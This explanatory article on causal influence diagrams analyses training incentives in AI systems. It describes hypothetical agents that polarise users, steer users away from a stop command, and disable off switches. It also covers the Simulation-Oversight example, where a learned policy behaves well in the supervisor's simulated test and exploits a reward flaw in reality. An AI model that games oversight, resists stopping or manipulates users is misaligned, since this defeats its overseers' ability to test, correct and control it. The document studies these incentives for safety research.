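# Causal influence diagrams for locating incentives in the training setup

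## What is a causal influence diagram, and what does it show about a training setup?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It has one kind of node for what an agent chooses, another for what the agent's score depends on, and a third for everything else relevant. Arrows into a choice show what the agent can observe, and all other arrows show cause and effect. AI safety researchers use CIDs, often before training, to work out which parts of the world a system could gain by influencing. For example, a recommender system scored on clicks might gain by changing its users' opinions.

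### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The agent receives a score, called the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. For a recommender, the state might be the user's reading history and present opinions, the action might be choosing a post, and the reward might be the number of clicks.

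The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

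A *policy*, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The *return* is the total reward with later rewards weighted less, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about a third as much as a click now. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A system finds such a policy through its *learning procedure*, which the MDP does not specify. This procedure includes everything that changes the policy during training. Its core is an *update rule*, the formula for changing the policy or its value estimates in response to one piece of experience. Q-learning, a classic example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The procedure may also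 include an outer loop around the update rule, such as one that trains many agents and copies the best scorers.

### Causal models and interventions

The causal part of a CID comes from the structural causal model (SCM), a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an SCM by four components. The first two are *exogenous* variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out, and *endogenous* variables, which the model describes. The third is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, that compute the variable's value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. All the uncertainty in the model is in this distribution, so the exogenous values determine all the others.

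One example from the same paper is a recommender that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts are D, the user's resulting opinions are O, and the clicks are U. Posts affect opinions, and both affect clicks, so the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U. Some invented numbers complete the model. Six users in ten are impressionable, and political posts harden their opinions. Everyone else stays mild, as does anyone who sees apolitical posts. A hardened user clicks ten times on political posts and a mild user twice, while any user clicks four times on apolitical posts. Whether a user is impressionable is the exogenous variable.

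An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x. If a recommender tends to send political posts to people who already hold hardened opinions, its logs will show such posts and opinions together even if the posts changed nobody's opinion. The intervention do(D = political) removes the user's influence on the choice of post, leaving only the effect of the posts. A variable's value under an intervention is its *potential response*. For example, O_d is the opinion the user would hold after do(D = d). For an impressionable user, O_political is hardened and O_apolitical is mild, and the model contains both values for the same person.

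### From causal model to influence diagram

A causal influence diagram (CID) turns a causal model into a decision problem by removing the function that determines each decision and leaving that choice to the agent. The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never form a loop, and it has three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares, in most drawings) stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes (usually diamonds) stand for the quantities whose sum the agent is to maximise. All other nodes are structure nodes. An arrow into a decision is an *information link* and shows something the agent can observe when it chooses. Every other arrow represents causal influence.

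The smallest useful case is a one-step MDP, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw with four nodes in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The first state S₁ and the action A₁ both point to the second state S₂, which points to the reward R₂. An information link runs from S₁ to A₁. The diagram shows that the agent knows its starting state and can affect its reward only through the next state.

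Adding functions and probabilities to the graph that determine every variable except the decision gives a structural causal influence model (SCIM). A policy is a function from the agent's observations to a decision, with its own exogenous variable so that it can randomise. Adding a policy to the SCIM gives an ordinary SCM, in which interventions and potential responses are defined as before. An optimal policy is one that gives the highest expected utility. In the recommender example, always showing political posts yields an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 clicks, compared with 4 for always showing apolitical posts, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

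The theorems in *Agent Incentives* apply only to diagrams with one decision. Such diagrams can still represent supervised learning (training on examples that come with correct answers). They can also represent an MDP if we treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision and the individual actions as its consequences.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. The modeller must still judge how finely to divide the world into variables, and that choice can hide a causal path. For example, the physical system that computes an agent's reward is part of the state of the world. A diagram that combines this system with the rest of the state looks harmless, but giving it a separate node shows a path from the agent's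 actions, through the reward function, to the reward.

Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal relationships. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges this but says they often follow directly from design choices for the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, which an engineer specified, but the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people that someone has to check.

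### What counts as an incentive

If users' opinions in the recommender example were fixed, so that every user stayed mild, political posts would earn 2 clicks and apolitical posts 4, and the optimal policy would switch to apolitical posts. The whole advantage of political posts in the original model therefore comes from the opinions they change. In this sense, a click-maximising recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues base a formal definition and a graphical test on this kind of comparison.

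If opinions can change again but hardened users click three times instead of ten, political posts earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 clicks, and the optimal policy leaves opinions unchanged. The graph still has every arrow, because it only shows where an incentive could arise. We need the numerical values to tell whether one does and how strong it is.

In this literature, an incentive is a property of an objective and an environment together, which is why neither calculation involved a neural network. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) state this at the outset of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. Their first example is the video game Pong, where any agent that scores by getting the ball past its opponent has an incentive to aim where the opponent cannot reach. This means that policies that aim there score better. The diagram does not show whether a particular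 trained network has some internal representation of the opponent, or whether it has found the better policy at all.

Predicting what a real system will do from what would score better means treating it as an agent with a utility. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues admit that this utility is "a kind of fiction", most obviously when engineers freeze a policy after training and deploy it with no reward signal. They defend the approach with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as an agent with goals. On this view, the utility need not correspond to anything physical inside the machine, as long as the predictions are accurate. The defence seems strongest for policies that training has brought close to optimal, and it weakens as policies get further from optimal. The researchers also grant that bounded rationality and adversarial inputs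 (inputs built to exploit a system's flaws) are not prominent in this kind of analysis.

### From advising people to predicting agents

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people think through hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, present the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, explains that the paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 and reached a journal only in 2005.

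The arrows in those diagrams stood for probabilistic dependence, not causation. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a 1994 paper that went online much later, illustrates the difference with a bet on a fair coin. Someone bets heads or tails, and the analyst leaves the coin out of the diagram. The chance of winning is one half for either bet, so probability gives no reason to draw an arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any given toss, the bet affects whether the person wins. To capture this, Heckerman and Shachter defined a special class of diagram, the causal influence diagram, whose arrows must also meet a causal condition.

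That condition applies only downstream of the decision. *Agent Incentives* requires every arrow to be causal because it also analyzes how an optimal decision would respond to upstream changes. One example is whether a university's grade predictor would give a different forecast if an applicant's race were different.

A separate precursor of the SCIM is the "functional influence diagram" that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 2002. Dawid (2014) prefers a decision-theoretic treatment of causality without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he considers more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically. His preference reflects a real difficulty with the functional approach. No data set contains both O_political and O_apolitical for the same person, because nobody can show one user both kinds of post, each as if the other had never been shown, and record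 both resulting opinions. The difficulty is milder inside a simulator, where an engineer can replay an episode with the same random seed and a different action.

Cognitive scientists had already used influence diagrams with causal arrows to model how people decide. In a 2019 paper, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, then at DeepMind, applied the diagrams to AI training. They started from a machine's objective and environment and asked what the machine would have an incentive to observe or control. The Causal Incentives Working Group, the research collective that formed around this work, now lists that paper as superseded by *Agent Incentives*.

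### Two diagrams for one training run

The diagrams are harder to use for predicting trained systems than for advising people, because a policy is the product of training, and training may in effect solve a different problem from the real one. Langlois and Everitt state that their influence diagrams describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the true causal structure of the process that generates its data.

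A system that forecasts share prices shows how the diagram of a training setup can differ from the diagram of the world. Traders act on forecasts from a trusted source, so those forecasts affect the price, and a prediction that a company will collapse may cause the collapse. If the developers train the system on historical prices, its answers during training cannot affect the prices used to score them, so the training diagram has no arrow from answer to price. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that once people start to use such a system, it goes on acting as if there were no such arrow, whether or not there is one. If the developers still score the system on accuracy but use prices recorded after traders have read its forecasts, the training diagram does have that arrow, and the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

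The update rule can create the same kind of gap. Because of the "max" in its formula, Q-learning updates as if the agent will take its best next action. When a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent, the structure that Q-learning optimises leaves out the supervisor's real influence on later actions.

An unwanted incentive can therefore have two sources, the reward and the learning procedure. The reward may increase with influence along some causal path in the world, as clicks increase when users' opinions harden. The learning procedure affects whether that path counts in training. Suppose a recommender's update rule credits each post only with the immediate clicks on that post. The diagram that the rule optimises then omits the slower path, in which today's posts harden opinions and hardened opinions bring in clicks months later. But if the company trains many such recommenders and each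 year copies the ones with the most clicks, this outer loop favours recommenders that happen to harden opinions, which restores the slower path. An engineer who inspected only the reward and the update rule would miss this incentive.

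## How does one read from the diagram which variables an agent has reason to control?

An agent has reason to control a variable if its decision affects the variable and the variable affects its utility. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. Without such a chain, the agent gains nothing by controlling the variable, whatever the functions and probabilities are. If there is a chain, whether the agent gains depends on those functions and probabilities.

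### The instrumental control incentive

A simpler recommender than the earlier one makes the test easy to follow. It shows each user one post, D, which is either political or apolitical. Political posts polarise every user, and apolitical posts leave every user neutral. The post and the user's opinion, O, together determine the click rate, U. The rates are invented:

| Post | Neutral user | Polarised user |
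|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Political | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An apolitical post leaves the user neutral and gets a click rate of 0.4, while a political post polarises the user and gets 0.6. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts. To test whether that policy depends on changing opinions, we keep the political post but give the user the opinion that an apolitical post would have produced. The click rate then falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

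That 0.2 is the value of a *nested counterfactual*, written U_{O_d}. O_d is the opinion the user would hold after some other decision d, and U_{O_d} is the click rate when the user holds that opinion but sees the post the policy actually chose.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, turn this comparison into a definition. A variable X has an *instrumental control incentive* (ICI) if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision context pa_D with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

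E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa_D].

The decision context is whatever the agent observes when it chooses. This recommender observes nothing, so it has only one context. Taking d to be the apolitical post gives 0.2 ≠ 0.6, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion.

The choice of d matters because if d were the political post, the user would be polarised as before and both sides of the inequality would equal 0.6. *Agent Incentives*, in which Everitt and colleagues use the present name, prints the same inequality without stating which d it refers to, so the 2020 wording is safer. The condition covers every optimal policy because an agent that can do equally well without X has no need to influence it.

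Because of the "≠" sign, an agent can also have an ICI on a variable that it does best to leave alone. Suppose polarised users clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The optimal policy would then be to show apolitical posts, which have a click rate of 0.4 and leave everyone neutral. If we keep those posts but polarise the user, the rate falls to 0.1, so there is still an ICI on opinion. This ICI means that the agent's score depends on what its choice does to opinions, not that the agent will change anybody's opinion.

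In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture the test another way. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that can affect utility only through X and one that acts in all other ways. X has an ICI if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

In statistics, the difference between the two expectations is a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Switching from the political post to the apolitical one has a natural indirect effect through opinion of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The natural direct effect, which changes the post but keeps the user polarised, is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The total effect of the switch is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The two effects do not add up to the total because each kind of post gets more clicks when the user's opinion matches it. So we cannot interpret the −0.4 as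 the share of the recommender's clicks that comes from polarising people.

### The path criterion

Computing an ICI requires numbers that designers seldom have, but the graph alone gives a weaker test. A diagram with one decision *admits* an ICI on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. This is the case exactly when a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node. X may be the end of the path, so clicks, which the system is built to earn, also have an ICI.

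The "only if" half is *soundness*. To prove it, suppose there is no such path. Then either D has no path to X, or X has no path to any utility node. In the first case, the decision cannot change X, so X_d equals X for every d, and setting X to X_d leaves it unchanged. In the second case, changing X does not affect utility. Either way, U_{X_d} = U for every setting of the exogenous variables, so the two expectations are equal in every context and under every policy, and there is no ICI.

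To prove the "if" half, called *completeness*, Carey and colleagues take a path from D through X to U and construct a model that has the incentive. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1. If we hold X at the value it would have had under D = 0, that 0 passes down the path and utility falls from 1 to 0.

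If the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive, but a path guarantees only that some model has it, and the proof uses an artificial model. For example, the earlier recommender had a path but no ICI on opinion when hardened users clicked only three times on political posts, because it then showed apolitical posts, which earned four clicks whatever the user's opinion.

That example depends on an exact tie. If hardened users clicked on apolitical posts 3.9 times instead of four, there would be a tiny ICI. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the existing proof that variables with an open path between them are statistically dependent in almost all models. If incentives are likewise present in almost all models whose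 graphs permit them, it will usually be more useful to ask how strong an incentive is than whether it exists.

The guarantee from a missing path holds only if the diagram has all the arrows it should. It also covers only one variable at a time, and Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that variables can act as proxies for each other. Suppose that anger makes users click and that whatever angers them also polarises them. A recommender with an ICI on anger would then polarise its users even if polarisation had no path to clicks.

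### Value of control and intent

Decision analysts had an older concept, the *value of control*, which asks whether the agent would do better if it could set X directly. Formally, we let the agent choose a new function g for X along with its policy. X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g].

Value of control can be positive even for variables the agent cannot affect, whereas the ICI covers only those its decision can affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a chess program. Its opponent's immediate resignation would always have positive value of control, even though no move can bring it about.

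The measure can also miss influence the agent already has. In the recommender above, an agent that could choose both the post and the opinion would pick the best of the four cells in the table, which is 0.6. It already gets 0.6, because political posts produce the opinion it would have picked. The value of control over opinion is therefore zero even though the ICI is present, and an engineer who computed only the value of control would find no problem. Everitt and colleagues call the ICI a refinement of value of control. This is true of their graphical criteria, since every graph that admits an ICI on X also admits positive value of control, but it is not true of every model.

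Intent is a third concept, and it can give a different answer. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse policy would do as well as the agent's own once the outcome for that variable was guaranteed. If polarisation were guaranteed, apolitical posts would earn 0.1, compared with 0.6 for political posts. By this test the recommender does not intend to polarise anyone, because it would show political posts anyway. Under Carey's "subtractive" test, an agent intends to influence a variable if its optimal policy would do at least as badly as the alternative without its effect on that variable. With opinions held neutral, political posts earn 0.2, which is worse than the 0.4 from apolitical posts, so by this test the recommender does intend to polarise people. Both tests have the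 same graphical criterion as the ICI, so the graph cannot show which description fits.

### Which observations an agent can use

The *value of information* of a variable is the gain in maximum expected utility from observing it before deciding. Carey's example is a player who earns one point for calling a fair coin correctly. The player averages 0.5 points without seeing the coin and always scores 1 after seeing it, so the value of information is 0.5. To compute it for a variable X that the agent does not observe, we add an information link from X to the decision D and compare the maximum expected utility with and without the link. X cannot be downstream of D, because the link would then create a loop.

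The graphical test for value of information is less simple than the one for control, because information can travel against the arrows. Wet ground is evidence of rain, though wetting the ground does not make it rain. The standard tool is *d-separation*, which tells us whether two variables can carry information about each other once we know a set of others, Z. It looks at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

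- it contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable is in Z;
- it contains a *collider*, A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

If all the paths are blocked, the variables are d-separated, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph.

The collider rule is the reverse of the first. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Seeing one doesn't help us predict the other until we learn whether they match. A report of whether they match is a collider, because both coins cause it, and once we have it, we can work out either coin from the other.

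An observation X is *nonrequisite* if it is d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the agent's other observations. A nonrequisite observation has no value of information. Decision analysts had known this for years, but Everitt and colleagues say they gave the first correct proof of the converse, that a requisite observation has positive value of information in at least one model. The converse needs a separate proof because an open path shows only that X and utility can be statistically dependent, and an agent might be unable to use that dependence to make a better decision.

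Their grade predictor illustrates the test. In the hypothetical university, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the grade. The predictor sees the applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is accuracy. High school is requisite because an open path runs from it through education to the grade. Gender is nonrequisite because it has no effect on grades in this example, and once we know the school and the prediction, every path from gender to accuracy is blocked. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Here, that removes only the link from gender.

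A diagram admits positive value of control for a variable X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision, because an agent can benefit from making its own observations more informative. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after checking the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. He might value control of the forecast, since he could make it more accurate. Controlling the newspaper's arrival has no value to him, because it can affect the grass only through his decision, and he can ignore it when deciding.

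### Response incentives and the stop command

A *response incentive* concerns influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the exogenous variables, an intervention on X changes the decision. The policy stays fixed under the intervention, so the agent cannot adapt its decision rule. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D.

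The soundness proof takes any optimal policy and makes it act as if its nonrequisite observations always had fixed values. Given what the agent already knows, those observations provide no further information about utility, so the new policy is still optimal, and it uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, changing X cannot change what this policy does.

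Carey's completeness proof uses the two-coin example again. An agent must state the second coin's value and sees only the first coin and a report of whether the two match. It needs both, since with either one alone it can only guess. If an intervention erased the first coin's value, a policy that had always been right would do no better than chance, so some of its decisions must have changed. The proof builds a chain of similar puzzles to fit any graph that meets the criterion.

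A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information. A predictor that already has an applicant's high school as an input would gain nothing from having the applicant's race as well. But race affects the school, and the prediction depends on the school, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that when this incentive exists, every optimal predictor is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that a change of race could change the prediction. If the university removes high school from the inputs, race would have value of information but no response incentive, because the predictor would have no path by which to respond to it.

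In that setting a response incentive is a problem. Designers do want one on a command to stop, because a system that no longer responds to that command is out of control. They do not want an ICI on the same command, because the system's score would then depend on how it affects whether the command comes. For example, if a chatbot earns reward for the length of its conversations, designers want it to end the conversation when the user asks, but not to steer the user away from asking.

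A response incentive means only that the agent's decision changes when the command changes. The chatbot could meet that condition by opening a new window whenever the user asked it to stop, so the graph shows whether the agent has an incentive to respond to the command, but not whether it would obey.

A single decision can't have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the same command. The response incentive needs a path from the command to the decision, and the ICI needs one from the decision to the command. Together these paths would form a loop, which the diagram can't contain. The chatbot's diagram therefore needs at least two decisions, an early one that affects whether the user gives the command and a later one that takes the command into account.

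### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision theory to such cases. The first is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, as in the MDP. This works only when there is one agent, and it doesn't show which step an incentive belongs to, which we need to know for the chatbot. The second is to fix the rules for every decision but one and analyse the one that remains. In practice, however, the other rules might adapt. For example, an opponent who knows that the agent has new information may play more cautiously.

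The result can also depend on which rules we fix. In Carey's example, an agent chooses two digits in turn to open a lock with the combination 9, 9, and it earns 1 only if both are right. If it chooses 9 first, the second decision has an ICI on the second digit. If it chooses 8 first, no second digit can open the lock, so the incentive disappears.

Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it appears under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. Each version implies the next, and the lock has every version except the first. If we treat the other decisions as ordinary chance nodes and the single-decision criterion finds no possible incentive at a given decision, none of the four versions can occur there.

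In 2022 van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved a stronger result for value of information, the first complete graphical criterion for diagrams with several decisions. In these diagrams, an observation at one step can be valuable because of what it allows at another. For example, a lookout who sees a ship can light a beacon for a commander who can see only the beacon. The proof uses a branching set of paths along which information and control can flow in this way.

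Their criterion applies to diagrams with *sufficient recall*, in which the agent may forget things only if they are no longer useful for later decisions. In these diagrams, we can find the best rule for the last decision first and then work backwards. That fails if, say, two decisions affect the same utility, the agent makes each without observing the other, and each carries information needed for the other. Carey's thesis shows that observations can matter in many diagrams without sufficient recall where earlier methods gave no answer, but there was still no complete criterion for such diagrams when he wrote it in 2024.

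### Side effects and impact incentives

An agent can also change a variable without gaining anything from the change. Suppose all users click on political posts at a rate of 0.6 and on apolitical posts at 0.4, whatever their opinions. Opinion then has no arrow to clicks and no ICI, but the optimal policy still polarises every user.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* had no name for this. Its June 2025 revision, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, adds the *impact incentive*, which Carey's thesis also sets out. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c > 0. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π, some setting ε of the exogenous variables gives

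E[δ(W^π(ε), W^π′(ε))] > c,

where W^π is the value of W under policy π. With "always show apolitical posts" as the baseline, and a distance of 1 between neutral and polarised, the optimal policy has a distance of 1 for every user.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. Unlike the ICI, this needs no path from W to utility. If the decision does not reach W, no policy can change W. If the decision reaches no utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If the decision reaches both, we can copy it along the paths to each, as in the ICI proof. The optimal policy must then choose 1, which gives W a different value than a baseline that always chooses 0.

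In any problem worth solving, the decision affects utility, so this criterion rules out only variables that the agent cannot affect. The useful information comes from the baseline and the distance, which can strongly affect the result. Carey writes that the impact incentive applies to every variable with an ICI. This is true of the graphical criteria, but in the first recommender, where opinion has an ICI, the impact is zero if the baseline is "always show political posts", because that is already the optimal policy.

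Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how the analyst draws the system. Carey takes an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a Q-learner makes one decision that affects the next state, and the next state affects the reward. If the diagram's utility is the reward, the path from decision to utility runs through the next state, which can therefore have an ICI. But the Q-learner can also be described as picking the action with the highest Q-value, which it computes from only the current state and the action. If the utility is the Q-value, the next state is no longer on the path, and any effect on it counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same system, and any harm it does to the next state may serve its reward just as well under either description, so the absence of an ICI in the second diagram is no evidence that the state is safe.

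## How can the same reward produce different incentives under different learning algorithms?

A reward function alone does not determine what an agent learns when something can change the agent's actions after its policy has chosen them. For example, a supervisor may block a dangerous action, or a damaged motor may make the wrong movement. Langlois and Everitt trained four learning algorithms in one such environment with the same reward and got three different policies. One policy behaved well in the supervisor's tests and exploited a flaw in the reward everywhere else. The policies differ because the algorithms make different assumptions about which action will come next.

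### Actions that differ from the policy

A *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP) is an MDP in which the environment might execute a different action from the one the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt write it as (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ), where P_S is the usual transition function and P_A is a new action-selection function. P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. An ordinary MDP is the special case P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s).

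A MAMDP therefore has two policies. The *virtual policy*, π, is the rule the agent has learned. The *empirical policy*, P_A(a | π, s), is the rule that the executed actions follow. A virtual policy is optimal for the MAMDP if it earns the highest expected return after all modifications.

If a supervisor forbids certain actions, P_A gives them probability zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For example, if a policy chooses a forbidden action 60% of the time and two permitted ones 30% and 10% of the time, the permitted actions will occur 75% and 25% of the time. P_A can also represent exploration noise, or errors from compressing a network to fit small hardware.

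P_A takes the whole policy as its input, not just the choice in the current state. It can therefore represent a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations before letting the agent proceed, or who tests the agent somewhere else first. Langlois and Everitt built their Simulation-Oversight environment around such a test. The agent starts in a state called Choice and picks whether to do a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). The environment sends it to the other one 10% of the time. There it can Complete the task, Exploit a flaw in the reward function, or Abort, and the episode ends with one of these rewards:

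| State | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent reaches Real, the supervisor first simulates what the agent's policy would do in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with Abort. The chance of an override in Real is therefore π(Exploit | Sim), which depends on the policy's behaviour in a different state. The supervisor never intervenes in Choice or Sim.

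### Two ways to avoid an override

An agent that loses reward through overrides could move to states where overrides matter less, for instance by disabling an off switch before anyone uses it. Langlois and Everitt say a learning algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers policies that do this. The agent could also avoid an override at the current step, by choosing an action that does not trigger a constraint or by having a policy that looks harmless to an inspector. They call a preference for such policies an *adversarial policy incentive*.

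Both can be defined in a diagram where the choice of the whole policy, Π, is a single decision and the supervisor's rule, P_A, is a variable with an arrow into Π. The arrow represents a mapping from P_A to Π, which the learning algorithm defines because it may produce different policies when trained under different rules. This holds even if the algorithm learns only from experience and the agent never sees the rule.

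An algorithm can avoid modifications only if its policy depends on P_A, which is a response incentive. Because P_A has no causes in the diagram and points straight at Π, the graph admits this incentive only if two directed paths run from P_A to the same reward. The *control path* passes through Π and the *information path* does not. The node where they meet is the one the agent gains by controlling:

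- If they meet before the control path has reached a state, the diagram admits an adversarial policy incentive. For example, P_A → Π → A₀ and P_A → A₀ meet at the action A₀.
- If they meet at or after a state on the control path, the diagram admits an adversarial state incentive. For example, P_A → Π → A₀ → S₁ → A₁ and P_A → A₁ meet at A₁, after the state S₁.

The MAMDP's diagram contains both pairs of paths. In Simulation-Oversight, going to Sim to avoid the supervisor would be a state-type response, and completing the task in Sim to pass the test would be a policy-type response.

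*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the problem so that readers don't mistake the arrow from P_A to Π for something the agent observes at each step. Each decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the action after any override, and no arrow runs from that variable back to the decision. The link between the supervisor's rule and the agent's rule appears only in a *mechanised causal graph*, which adds a node for the rule that determines each variable.

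### Four objectives that agree until someone intervenes

For an ordinary MDP, several equations give the same optimal policies, so a programmer can use whichever is easiest to solve. Langlois and Everitt show that these equations give different policies for a MAMDP. The values for Simulation-Oversight below are calculated from its payoffs, without discounting.

*Reward maximisation* chooses the policy with the highest return:

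π = arg max_π E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | Π = π].

An algorithm that compares whole policies by the reward they actually earn includes the supervisor's effect in each policy's score. Its solutions are exactly the optimal policies of the modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP), so it optimises the full MAMDP diagram and admits both adversarial incentives. In Simulation-Oversight, the best policy goes to Real and Exploits there, but Completes the task in Sim, so it passes the supervisor's test.

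*Bellman optimality* asks for a table of action values and a policy that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′}[max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)] and π(s) = arg max_a Q(s, a).

P_A does not appear in either equation. Q(s, a) is the value of *executing* a in state s, and a supervisor who changes how often a happens does not change what follows once it has happened. The supervisor could still affect this value through the next action, but the "max" always uses the value of the best one. The equations and their solutions are therefore the same as those for the MDP without a supervisor. In the corresponding diagram, P_A still points to Π but no longer to the actions, so there is no information path and neither adversarial incentive.

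In Simulation-Oversight, Exploit is worth 3 in Real and 1 in Sim under this objective. Going to Real is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for Sim. The resulting policy goes to Real and tries to Exploit, although the supervisor will stop it.

The other two objectives replace the "max" with an average over the next action and require the policy to be greedy, meaning that it always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. In an MDP, the next action comes from π. In a MAMDP, it could come from π or from P_A. *Virtual policy value* uses π:

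Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} E_{a′ ∼ π(s′)}[Q(s′, a′)].

Again P_A is absent, so the solutions are the optimal policies of the unsupervised MDP, and the diagram admits neither incentive. *Empirical policy value* takes the next action from the distribution that the environment really uses:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} E_{a′ ∼ P_A(· | π, s′)}[Q(s′, a′)].

This Q is the true value of executing action a now and then letting the supervised agent continue. But the greedy step picks an action as if the environment were certain to execute it. The objective therefore accounts for later overrides but ignores any override of the current action, so it admits an adversarial state incentive and no adversarial policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt draw the objective's diagram for only one step, with the later policy held fixed, because the full objective is not a well-defined optimisation problem.

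Under this objective the Simulation-Oversight agent still tries to Exploit in both places. But going to Real now leads to a forced Abort and is worth 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Going to Sim is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent goes to Sim.

### The algorithms behind the objectives

*Evolution strategies* are designed to maximise reward. They make many slightly altered copies of a policy, run each one, and shift the policy towards the copies that received the most reward. Langlois and Everitt used a version called UH-CMA-ES, which works only from policies and their returns and does not model states or steps.

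The other three algorithms all update Q-values step by step, and the estimate they change is the one for the action that the environment *executed*. If the supervisor replaces Exploit with Abort, the penalty of −3 counts against Abort, and the estimate for Exploit stays as it was. The algorithms differ only in the target that they move the estimate towards:

- Q-learning uses R + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a), which matches Bellman optimality.
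- Virtual Sarsa uses R + γQ(S_{t+1}, A′), with A′ sampled from the policy. This matches virtual policy value.
- Empirical Sarsa uses R + γQ(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}), with A_{t+1} the action that the environment executes next. This matches empirical policy value.

Sarsa is named after the sequence its update uses, which is state, action, reward, state, action. Without a supervisor, the two versions draw the next action from the same distribution, so a programmer has no reason to consider which one the code uses.

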